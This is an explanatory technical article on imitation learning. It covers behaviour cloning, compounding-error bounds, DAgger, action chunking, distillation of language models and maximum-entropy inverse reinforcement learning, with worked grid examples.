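# Behaviour cloning and imitation learning: inferring policies, rewards and rules from observed behaviour

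## What can be learned from watching an agent act

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from examples of behaviour. An engineer who wants a robot to stack plates can rarely write down every movement in advance. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes two alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the engineer scores the robot's attempts and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. In imitation learning, the engineer demonstrates the task and an algorithm adjusts the robot until its behaviour resembles the demonstration.

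An observer may also study an agent without intending to copy it, perhaps to predict what it will do or to learn whether there is anything it can be relied on not to do. The agent might be a person, an animal or a program whose workings the observer cannot read. As in imitation learning, the observer works from a record of the situations the agent met and, if available, what it did in them. The observer can try to infer the agent's policy (what it does in each situation), its reward (what it is pursuing) or its rules (what it must always or never do). A policy, a reward and a set of rules can all fit the same record perfectly and still lead to different predictions when the situation changes.

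### States, actions, policies and rewards

Most of the research uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, write it with five parts:

- a set of states, where a state is a description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions open to the agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a certain action in a certain state;
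- a reward function, which attaches a number to each state and action;
- a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An agent following a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states it passes through, along with its actions if they were recorded. A trajectory given to a learner as an example is a demonstration, and the agent that produced it is the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that collects the most total reward. In imitation learning, the learner has demonstrations instead of a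 reward function.

Rules need their own definition because a rule such as "never enter a red tile" applies to a whole trajectory rather than a single step. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification as the set of trajectories of some fixed length that comply with the rule. A trajectory is either in the set or outside it. Rules defined this way can depend on history, as in the paper's example of a robot that has stepped in water and must cross a drying tile before it recharges. An ordinary reward function depends only on the present state and action, so it could express this rule only if the state also recorded whether the robot had stepped in water and not yet dried off.

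An observer can infer a reward function or a rule from an agent's behaviour even if the agent contains neither. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) point out in *Machine Theory of Mind* that people get to know strangers without estimating their neural activity. People rely on high-level models of desires and beliefs, and the test of such a model is how much it helps with prediction and planning. The same test applies to a reward function inferred from behaviour, which may predict an agent well even if it bears little resemblance to the mechanism that produced the behaviour.

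### A detour on a small grid

Consider a grid of three tiles by three. An agent starts at the bottom left, its goal is at the bottom right, and the tile between them is red. It can move one tile up, down, left or right. The straight path takes two moves and crosses red. The observer sees the agent take four moves instead, along the arrows:

| · | · | · |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| → | → | ↓ |
| start ↑ | red | goal |

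One way to describe this behaviour is as a policy, here a table with four entries: go up at the bottom left, right at the middle left, right at the centre, and down at the middle right. The table reproduces the trajectory exactly and requires no guess about what the agent wants.

The observer could also explain the behaviour with a reward function. Suppose the agent receives 10 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for every move and loses a further 5 for entering red, with no discounting. The detour then earns 10 − 4 = 6, and the straight path earns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. Only one four-move route avoids red, so an agent that maximises its total reward will follow exactly the trajectory the observer saw.

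The last account is the rule "never enter red". An agent that never left its starting tile would also obey this rule, so it explains the detour only when combined with an aim, such as reaching the goal in as few moves as the rule permits. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues include part of the aim in their specification, which requires the robot to reach a charging tile without touching lava on the way. They concede that a yes-or-no rule cannot express an instruction like "run as fast as possible", but argue that one can often recast it as a task with a clear success condition, such as winning a race.

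### Where the explanations part

On the original grid, the reward and the rule lead to the same behaviour, but a longer detour would separate them. A route that avoids red and takes *k* moves more than the straight path earns 8 − *k*, while crossing always earns 3, so crossing is better under this reward once *k* exceeds 5. (Detours between two given tiles on a grid lengthen by two moves at a time, so the change comes at six.) If a builder adds a fourth row at the top and walls off the two tiles directly above the red one, the way round takes eight moves and earns 2. An agent with the reward function above then walks over the red tile, while an agent bound by the rule makes the longer trip and, if the builder closes that route as well, never reaches its destination.

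The policy table does worse than either. Its first entry sends the agent up, and its second sends it right, into the new wall, where it stays. Even for the original grid, the table has no entries for the red tile or the three tiles of the top row, because the agent never visited them. If something pushes the agent into the top right corner, someone with the reward function can immediately work out what it should do (go down twice, for a total of 8), while someone with only the table has to guess from the nearest tile that has an entry.

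Whether the reward or the rule deserves more trust depends on what red stands for. If red is a toll, the reward function is correct, and an agent that avoids red however long the detour is wasteful. If red is lava, a penalty of 5 is too small, though the error did no harm on the first grid. The single trajectory fits both readings, because any penalty above 2 makes the detour the better path.

A reward inferred by an algorithm can fail in a similar way to one invented for a toy example. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave a standard inference method demonstrations of a robot recharging while it avoided lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent maximising the inferred reward also avoided the lava and recharged. But when they removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the path with the highest discounted reward ran through the lava. This is one case, chosen by researchers who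 were arguing for rules, and they acknowledge that a different discount factor could have prevented the failure. However, somebody would have had to notice the problem and retune the discount factor by hand, which defeats much of the purpose of learning the task from demonstrations.

The usual argument for inferring rewards is also about change. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write that researchers often prefer an inferred reward to a copied policy when the learner must outperform the demonstrator, when it must work in a new environment, or when people need to interpret what it has learned. They add that a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is. In the grid example, three numbers give the reward for every tile under any arrangement of walls. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017),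 in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also say that policies transfer less well than rewards. But they note that a reward inferred in one environment can fail in another if the method has mixed facts about the first environment into it.

A reward function is portable, but to predict actions from it, the observer must assume something about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this link the planner, and it includes any biases the agent has. The sums above assumed a flawless planner; a forgetful or short-sighted agent with the same reward might act differently. Methods that infer a reward also typically alternate between guessing the reward and working out how to act on it. The second step requires the learner to try actions out, which takes time and, for a car on a public road, can be dangerous. By contrast, Torabi,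 Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation*, note that behaviour cloning, which learns a policy directly from recorded states and actions, needs no further contact with the environment.

### Origins

Copying the policy directly was the first approach. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1988) describes a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that used camera and laser images to steer a converted van. It drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The network was trained on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct steering direction. Learning from a human driver was still only planned. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), the network learned to control the van in under five minutes by watching a person drive, and then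 drove at up to 20 miles per hour. It learned to predict the person's steering direction from the current camera image. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* sets out this method in detail.

The name "behavioural cloning" comes from Donald Michie, according to Urbančič and Bratko (1995) in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, a Slovene article on the technique. In an early example, *Learning to Fly*, Sammut and colleagues (1992) logged people's actions in a flight simulator and fed the log to a program that built a decision tree (a series of simple tests ending in an action) rather than a neural network. They then turned the tree into an autopilot and tested it on a strict flight plan.

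Work on recovering the reward began about a decade later. Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) treated it mathematically in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, which has been a problem for the field ever since. They offered three algorithms for choosing among these functions, the last of which needs only a finite number of observed trajectories. They intended the methods for apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert, and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising, which involves no imitation.

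### The papers of 2018

Arora and Doshi (2018) survey inverse reinforcement learning, which they define as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to specify the reward by hand. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) instead copies a neural network's policy into a decision tree, because existing tools can prove things about a tree that they cannot feasibly prove about a large network.

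| Work | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Torabi and colleagues | Demonstrations without actions, plus the learner's own exploration | A policy |
| Bastani and colleagues | A trained network open to queries, with its estimate of each action's value | A small decision tree that copies the network |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | Past trajectories of many agents, and a few from a new one | Predictions of the new agent's actions and goals |
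| Fu and colleagues | Demonstrations with actions, plus access to the environment | A reward function meant to survive a change in the environment |
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Demonstrations with actions, a model of the environment and a pool of candidate rules | The most probable rule |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | The agent's complete policy and a full description of its environment | A proof that these do not determine a unique reward and planner |

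These projects shared a question but were separate and had different aims. Torabi and colleagues wanted robots to learn from the tutorial videos on YouTube. Bastani and colleagues wanted guarantees for safety-critical controllers, and Armstrong and Mindermann were worried about machines that infer human values incorrectly. The two groups with members at Berkeley both started from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a statistical method from 2008, but Fu and colleagues set out to make inferred rewards more robust, while Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argued for replacing rewards with rules.

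The projects also differ in how much the observer gets to see, which matters when comparing their results. Bastani and colleagues can query their network for its action in any state. Rabinowitz and colleagues let the observer watch states and actions but hide each agent's reward function, policy and identity. Torabi and colleagues withhold even the demonstrator's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann, who report the negative result, assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further watching could add nothing.

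## Behaviour cloning and the growth of its errors

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded step as a labelled example, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. A program that learns to predict the action from the state has learned a policy. This is supervised learning, the technique behind programs that recognise faces in photographs. Unlike a wrong guess about one photograph, which has no effect on the next, a wrong action changes the next state in which the policy must act.

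### The objective and the training procedure

A policy gives action *a* in state *s* the probability π(*a* | *s*). The log loss for a recorded step is log(1/π(*a* | *s*)), where *a* is the action the demonstrator took. The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, 4.6 when it is 0.01, and infinite when it is 0. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to minimise the total loss over all steps of all demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that this objective is very widely used in practice and also underlies language models, for which the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

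The procedure runs as follows:

1. Record demonstrations, set a few aside for checking, and break the rest into pairs of state and action.
2. Choose a family of policies, usually a neural network design, and give the network random weights.
3. Take a batch of pairs and compute the loss on each.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and go back to step 3 until the loss on the held-out demonstrations stops falling.
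5. Run the policy: observe the state, draw an action from the network's probabilities (or take the most probable one), act, and repeat.

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network commonly outputs the centre of a bell curve. If the curve has a constant width, minimising the log loss is the same as minimising the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions.

The policy does not act until step 5, so the loss on held-out demonstrations measures only how well the policy predicts the demonstrator's actions in states the demonstrator reached.

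### Why errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw the consequences in the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person drove laps of a track that floats in space, and a linear model learned from those laps to steer using a shrunken image of the screen. The clone kept falling off the track, and more laps of demonstration did not help. The person's laps were very similar, so the clone learned little from them about recovering after it drifted.

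This problem, called compounding error, differs from causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, and from the difficulties that arise when demonstrators vary in skill.

Ross and Bagnell had already bounded the damage in an earlier paper. Let *T* be the number of steps (the horizon), and suppose each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning the chance that it would choose a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the steps of the demonstrator's own trajectories. For a deterministic demonstrator, the bound follows from a short argument:

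- Run the clone and the demonstrator side by side from the same start, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states.
- The chance that the first disagreement comes at step *t* is therefore at most ε*ₜ*, the clone's error rate at step *t* in the demonstrator's states.
- From then on the clone could do as badly as possible, which adds at most 1 for each of the remaining steps, and so at most *T* in all.
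- Summing over steps, the extra cost is at most *T* × (ε₁ + … + ε*_T*). The bracket equals *T*ε, so the bound is *T*²ε.

If a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step and cannot recover, the chance that it is still on course after *t* steps is 0.99*ᵗ*. In a task of 100 steps, it spends about 37 steps off course on average, which is the sum of 1 − 0.99*ᵗ* for *t* from 1 to 100. A clone that could recover immediately from each mistake would average one. In a task of 10 steps, the clone that cannot recover averages 0.53 steps off course, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the loss by about 70.

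In this case the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the policy can't make mistakes on more than 100 steps. The bound is more informative when errors are rare. Ross and colleagues point out that its quadratic growth cannot be improved without further assumptions. They cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from its previous output. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, his formula gives about 29 mistakes.

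### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do when it has gone astray. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works in rounds:

1. Clone the demonstrator from ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

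In the early rounds, the demonstrator can take over for a fraction of the steps, so that a poor clone does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never visit. After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever policy does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each on the floating track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the ordinary clone had no examples of standing right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies learned to get free because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the planner had labelled those states.

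The improved bound depends on *u*, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. To derive the bound, we start with the demonstrator in control for the whole task and hand control to the learner one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each handover adds at most *u* to the cost, and only if the learner and the demonstrator disagree at that step. Adding up the handovers gives an extra cost of at most *uT*ε. If *u* is 3, the task has 100 steps and the error rate is 1%, the extra cost is at most 3.

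So the cost grows linearly with the horizon if the demonstrator can recover from any mistake within a few steps. If a mistake can be irreversible, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. Also, ε is now the error rate in states that the learner reaches, where a small model may predict the demonstrator less accurately than in the states the demonstrator usually visits.

DAgger's practical drawback is that it needs a demonstrator on call, which can be expensive or impossible. (Bastani and colleagues avoid this in VIPER, their method for extracting decision trees, which builds on DAgger but uses a network as the demonstrator.)

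### How log loss can remove the horizon

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap between behaviour cloning and these methods is smaller than researchers had thought. They assumed a fixed number of demonstrations, rather than the fixed error rate per step used in the older argument, and asked how often the resulting clone departs from the demonstrator at any point in a trajectory.

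The reason this helps is easiest to see when every candidate policy is deterministic and one of them is the demonstrator's. A single disagreement with the data gives a candidate infinite loss, so a candidate that would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction *q* of trajectories matches all *n* demonstrations with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If there are |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad matches them all is at most |Π|(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*, which falls below δ once *q* exceeds log(|Π|/δ)/*n*. So with confidence 1 − δ, the clone departs from the demonstrator in at most that fraction of trajectories, however long they are. A trajectory with a departure loses at most *R*, the largest total reward available, so the expected shortfall is at most *R* log(|Π|/δ)/*n*.

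Foster and colleagues prove a version that also covers candidates with probabilistic actions. The clone's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8*R* × log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*.

On a grid of nine tiles with four moves, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, the bound at 95% confidence is about 129/*n*, so 1,300 demonstrations guarantee that the clone's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's. This holds whether an episode lasts 10 steps or 10,000. If the agent can instead earn 1 at every step for 100 steps, *R* is 100 and the same number of demonstrations guarantees a shortfall of at most about 10. With reward available at every step, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas in the older analysis it grew with the square of the horizon.

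These numbers become useless for large models if one simply counts policies. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings, so the same guarantee would require almost 900 million demonstrations. The result is useful for showing how the data requirement scales with the horizon.

This does not contradict the worked case of 37 lost steps. A policy that errs on 1% of steps departs from the demonstrator in 63% of 100-step trajectories, so in this setting a few demonstrations would usually reveal its errors. Longer demonstrations lower the error rate per step, which offsets the extra time errors have to compound.

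The guarantee rests on several assumptions, and the horizon can return if any of them fails:

- *The policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.* A robot with worse sensors than its human teacher may be unable to represent what the teacher does. The remaining error can then grow with the horizon in the old way.
- *The demonstrator is deterministic.* If it acts at random, the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of *n*. When every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon.
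- *The policy shares its parameters across steps.* If it has separate parameters for each step, log |Π| grows in proportion to the horizon. In this case DAgger retains an advantage.
- *The total reward has a fixed limit.* Otherwise *R* itself grows with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues also prove, under the first three assumptions, that no method can improve on the linear growth for every policy class, even if it can ask the demonstrator questions. They still expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. In one example they construct, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict but easy to correct for afterwards, and DAgger only has to learn the correction.

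In their experiments, the shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow when the task was to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to longer strings requiring a more complex policy, which would make |Π| larger.

### Continuous actions

A copied chess move can match the demonstrator's exactly, but a copied steering angle is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this undermines the argument above. Given *n* exact points from a reasonably smooth curve, a learner can estimate the curve to within about 1/*n*, but in the worst case its estimate will almost never be exactly right at any other point. So if any difference counts as a departure, the clone departs from the demonstrator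 at every step.

The outcome then depends on whether small differences grow or fade. Engineers call a system stable if the effect of a nudge dies away. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning can be unsafe even in a stable system. In their proof, the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which of two possible worlds it is in. The state has two coordinates, and the informative demonstrations lie along only one of them. Each step multiplies an error along the other coordinate by a factor that depends on the world and on *a*, which measures how strongly the policy reacts to the error. For one choice of settings, the factor is 1.2 + *a* in one world and *a* − 0.95 in the other. These numbers are always 2.15 apart, so they cannot both lie between −1 and 1. In at least one world, the error therefore grows by at least 7.5% per step, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 within 100 steps. A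 policy that did nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not reproduce the demonstrated actions.

Their theorem covers "simple" policies, whose action is a smooth function of the present state, possibly with added noise that has the same distribution in every state. For some stable systems, any such policy's error in use is at least proportional to 1.05*ᵀ* times the achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 130. If the system is unstable without the demonstrator's corrections, the factor can be 2*ᵀ*, and no method that learns from the demonstrations alone can avoid it, even with policies that use all past observations.

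These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues had no trouble with the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions. But the constructed system shows how misleading a validation score can be. When Simchowitz and colleagues trained an ordinary clone on it, the validation loss fell throughout training while the error in use rose, and random actions did better than any of the learned policies.

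Seo (2026) concludes in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* that the effect of a policy's errors also depends on the low-level controller that moves a robot's joints towards the positions the policy outputs. Stiff, lightly damped controllers amplify these errors more than soft, heavily damped ones, so the set-up with the lower validation loss can perform worse.

*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies rounding the actions to a fixed set of values, which makes exact matches possible again. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding errors can themselves compound exponentially, but they also show that plain cloning avoids exponential growth when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path.

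Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turn that into a method in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. While the demonstrator acts, the engineer adds random noise to the actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show the demonstrator recovering from small deviations. Training on a mix of these recordings and undisturbed demonstrations prevents errors from growing exponentially in smooth systems that the demonstrator can keep stable. Unlike DAgger, the method needs only one round of data collection. On a simulated running robot, it performed about as well as methods that go back to the demonstrator repeatedly.

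### Action chunking

Zhang and colleagues prove that a different remedy, action chunking, suffices for systems that are stable on their own. The policy predicts the next several actions at once and carries them out before observing the system again. During a chunk it cannot react to its own errors, so it cannot amplify them, and the system's stability shrinks them before the next observation. With long enough chunks, the error when the policy is deployed stays within a constant multiple of the training error, regardless of the horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

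Robot engineers adopted chunking before anyone had this explanation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) gives the usual rationale that a policy that receives observations less often makes fewer decisions, so errors have fewer chances to compound.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) tests the rationale that chunking helps by reducing the number of decisions. It uses a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw *k* steps earlier. This policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if it does as well as chunking, having fewer decisions cannot be the reason for the gain.

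Their theory gives both the same bound. They assume deterministic dynamics in which a difference between two states, or between two actions, carries over to the next state without growing. If the robot is off course by *e*, an ordinary policy may respond with an action that is also wrong by *e*, which leaves the robot off by 2*e*. Over *T* steps the error can grow to order 2*ᵀ*ε, and Lazzati and colleagues construct a case where it does. A policy that acts on a single old observation for *k* steps adds at most *e* at each step, so after *k* steps the error is at most (*k* + 1)*e* instead of 2*ᵏe*. Over the whole task, its bound is of order (*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*) × ε. For 20 steps, the factor multiplying ε is about a million for the ordinary policy and 121 for this one with *k* = 10. The delayed policy has the same bound because it also acts on old observations, made when the robot had drifted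 less.

The bound holds only if the policy accurately predicts the demonstrator's later actions from the old observation. It is also far too loose to predict success rates, since the factor is still 26 billion at 100 steps and *k* = 10. When the robot accepts target positions and reaches them almost exactly, similar arguments give much slower growth, of order *T*²ε for an ordinary policy and *T*²ε/*k* for the other two.

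The experiments used two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Libero and Robomimic, with human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the tasks. The last column is for a policy that picks a delay at random at each step.

| Tasks | Ordinary policy | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
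| Libero-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero, a fixed delay gained about as much as chunking, and on the largest set it gained more. On Robomimic, it recovered only part of chunking's benefit. On three tasks with a real robot arm, a fixed delay again beat the ordinary policy but generally fell short of chunking, while random delays matched or beat chunking. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also behaves like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it has learned to predict each action from several moments. In support of this idea, training an ensemble of separate networks raised success on the Transport task from 12.6% to 41.5%.

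They also found a cause of the gains that is unrelated to compounding. On Libero, the observation from 10 steps earlier predicted a person's action better than the current one did. People opening a drawer, for example, pause at the handle for several steps before they pull. The scene does not change during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current observation cannot determine when to end it. The results come mostly from robots that choose 15 to 20 actions per second, but at 50 to 60 per second, a delayed policy no longer matched chunking.

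### Which assumptions separate the results

The results differ mainly in what they hold fixed and in whether the learner can match the demonstrator exactly.

| Setting | Growth of the error with horizon *T* |
|---|---|
| Fixed error rate per step in the demonstrator's states | *T*² at worst |
| Fixed error rate in the learner's own states, quick recovery possible | *T* |
| Fixed number of demonstrations, exact matching possible, shared parameters, deterministic demonstrator | None if the total reward is capped, *T* if every step pays |
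| Continuous actions, stable system, simple policy | At least 1.05*ᵀ* in the worst case, up to a ceiling |
| Continuous actions, stable system, long enough chunks | None beyond the growth in training error |
| Continuous actions, unstable system, ordinary demonstrations only | 2*ᵀ* in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

For text or board games, the result of Foster and colleagues applies, provided the model is large enough to represent the demonstrator. For a robot, the first question is whether the system the policy controls is stable. A robot arm that tracks target positions usually is, because its low-level controller corrects small deviations, and this may explain why chunking works so well there. If the system is unstable, a better algorithm cannot make up for demonstrations that never include a recovery, so the engineer has to change how people collect them.

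The two theories of chunking also rest on different assumptions about disturbances. Zhang and colleagues assume that disturbances fade over time, which lets them remove the growth in error. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that disturbances do not grow by themselves, so their bound can still rise very quickly with the horizon.

### Where cloning is used in 2026

Cloning is widespread in robotics. According to Lazzati and colleagues, virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies, and nearly every large training effort since 2023, use some form of chunking. Many of these systems are vision–language–action models, which take images and a written instruction as input and output robot actions. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that completing a task depends on the physical effects of the robot's actions, so a plausible sequence of actions is not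 enough.

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is also behaviour cloning. The developer collects good responses, and the model learns to predict each next piece of text from what came before. If a stronger model wrote the responses, this is a form of distillation, with the stronger model as teacher and the weaker one as student. On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text: the student writes the response, and the teacher predicts the next piece of text at each point.

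The on-policy version often works better in practice, even when the teacher and student have the same architecture, so that the student should be able to represent the teacher's policy. The theory of Foster and colleagues might suggest that the on-policy version is unnecessary, since text consists of discrete choices. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, which assumes that the teacher is a noisy version of an ideal expert and makes a random choice with probability η at each step. A clone can still match the noisy teacher, but the aim is now to do as well as the ideal expert.

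Learning from long finished responses then takes very many demonstrations. A response of *T* steps is free of noise with probability roughly (1 − η)ᵀ, so examples of good behaviour late in a long response become rare. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations must grow exponentially with length once the noise rate η exceeds about 1/*T*. With 1% noise, the number needed is multiplied by about 3 for 100 steps and by more than 20,000 for 1,000. If the student can instead query the teacher on its own partial responses, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the length. That result assumes the student's developer knows how the noise behaves. When the ideal expert is deterministic, Sriraman and colleagues prove guarantees without this assumption, as long as there is not too much noise.

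In tests on adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and on school mathematics problems, a variant of on-policy distillation was competitive with ordinary cloning when the teacher was clean, and did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy.

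## Inferring the reward a demonstrator is pursuing

The main attractions of inverse reinforcement learning are that an inferred reward may still work in surroundings where a copied policy fails, and that people can read it if it is simple enough. Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe computer intruders by six weights, for preferences such as causing serious damage, erasing evidence or staying in the system for a long time. They infer the weights from the logs of real attacks, so an analyst could compare two intruders who used different tools. (Nobody knows the intruders' true preferences, so the only check available was whether two inference methods agreed.)

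Inferring a reward is difficult because many reward functions fit any behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward under which everything they did was optimal.

### Maximum-entropy inference

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle both problems by modelling the demonstrator as noisily rational. Any path is possible, but better paths are more likely:

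P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A reward of zero everywhere now predicts that the agent wanders at random, which the demonstrations can contradict.

The exponential form above follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Ziebart and colleagues describe each path by features, such as how many miles of motorway it contains, and take the reward to be a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because any other would favour some paths in ways the feature counts do not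 support.

Consider again the grid on which an agent earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every move. Suppose the observer knows this much, but not the penalty *x* for entering the red tile, and that the agent can take only the four-move detour or the straight path. The detour is worth 6 and the straight path 8 − *x*. If the agent takes the detour 9 times in 10, the detour is 9 times as likely as the straight path, so

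exp(6 − (8 − *x*)) = 9, which gives *x* − 2 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and *x* ≈ 4.2.

A flawless agent would always take the detour, which would show only that the penalty is more than 2. The noisy agent's occasional crossings of red let the observer estimate the size of the penalty, but the estimate depends on how noisy the observer assumes the agent to be. If the agent were twice as sensitive to reward, the same choices would imply a penalty of 3.1. The standard error of the estimate is about 1 with 10 trips and about 0.1 with 1,000. If the agent takes the detour every time, the fit keeps improving as the penalty grows, so there is no best estimate unless the observer adds some preference for small weights.

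With many features and paths, there is no such shortcut. The algorithm starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that makes the demonstrations more likely. This direction, the gradient, turns out to be

average feature counts in the demonstrations − average feature counts predicted under the current weights.

On the grid, the feature is the number of times the agent enters red, and its observed average is 0.1. With a penalty of 2, the two paths are equally good and the predicted average is 0.5, so the algorithm raises the penalty. A penalty of 4 gives a predicted average of 0.12, and a penalty of 4.2 gives 0.1. This matches the observed average, so the gradient is zero and the search ends.

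If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features the learner uses, a learner that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts will earn as much reward on average as the demonstrator, even if it has inferred the wrong weights. This guarantee covers only the environment of the demonstrations, so it does not show that the inferred reward will carry over to another.

Computing the predicted counts takes the most computation, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the paths by using two passes. The backward pass starts from the end and sums the exponentiated rewards of all paths that could follow each state, which gives the probability of each action. The forward pass starts from the beginning and uses these probabilities to find how often the agent visits each state. The method requires a model of the environment and repeats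 both passes every time it adjusts the weights.

They tried this on the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicts the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for the fastest-route model. The best rival method for inferring rewards scored 77.7% and 50.8% on the same two measures. The inferred reward was easy to interpret because it gave each type of road and turn a penalty in seconds. It also added 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which penalises routes made up of many short roads.

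The model applies the exponential to whole paths, but applying it to single actions can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. If the agent instead chooses its first road by comparing only the best route each one leads to, it picks each road half the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a road get 25% each.

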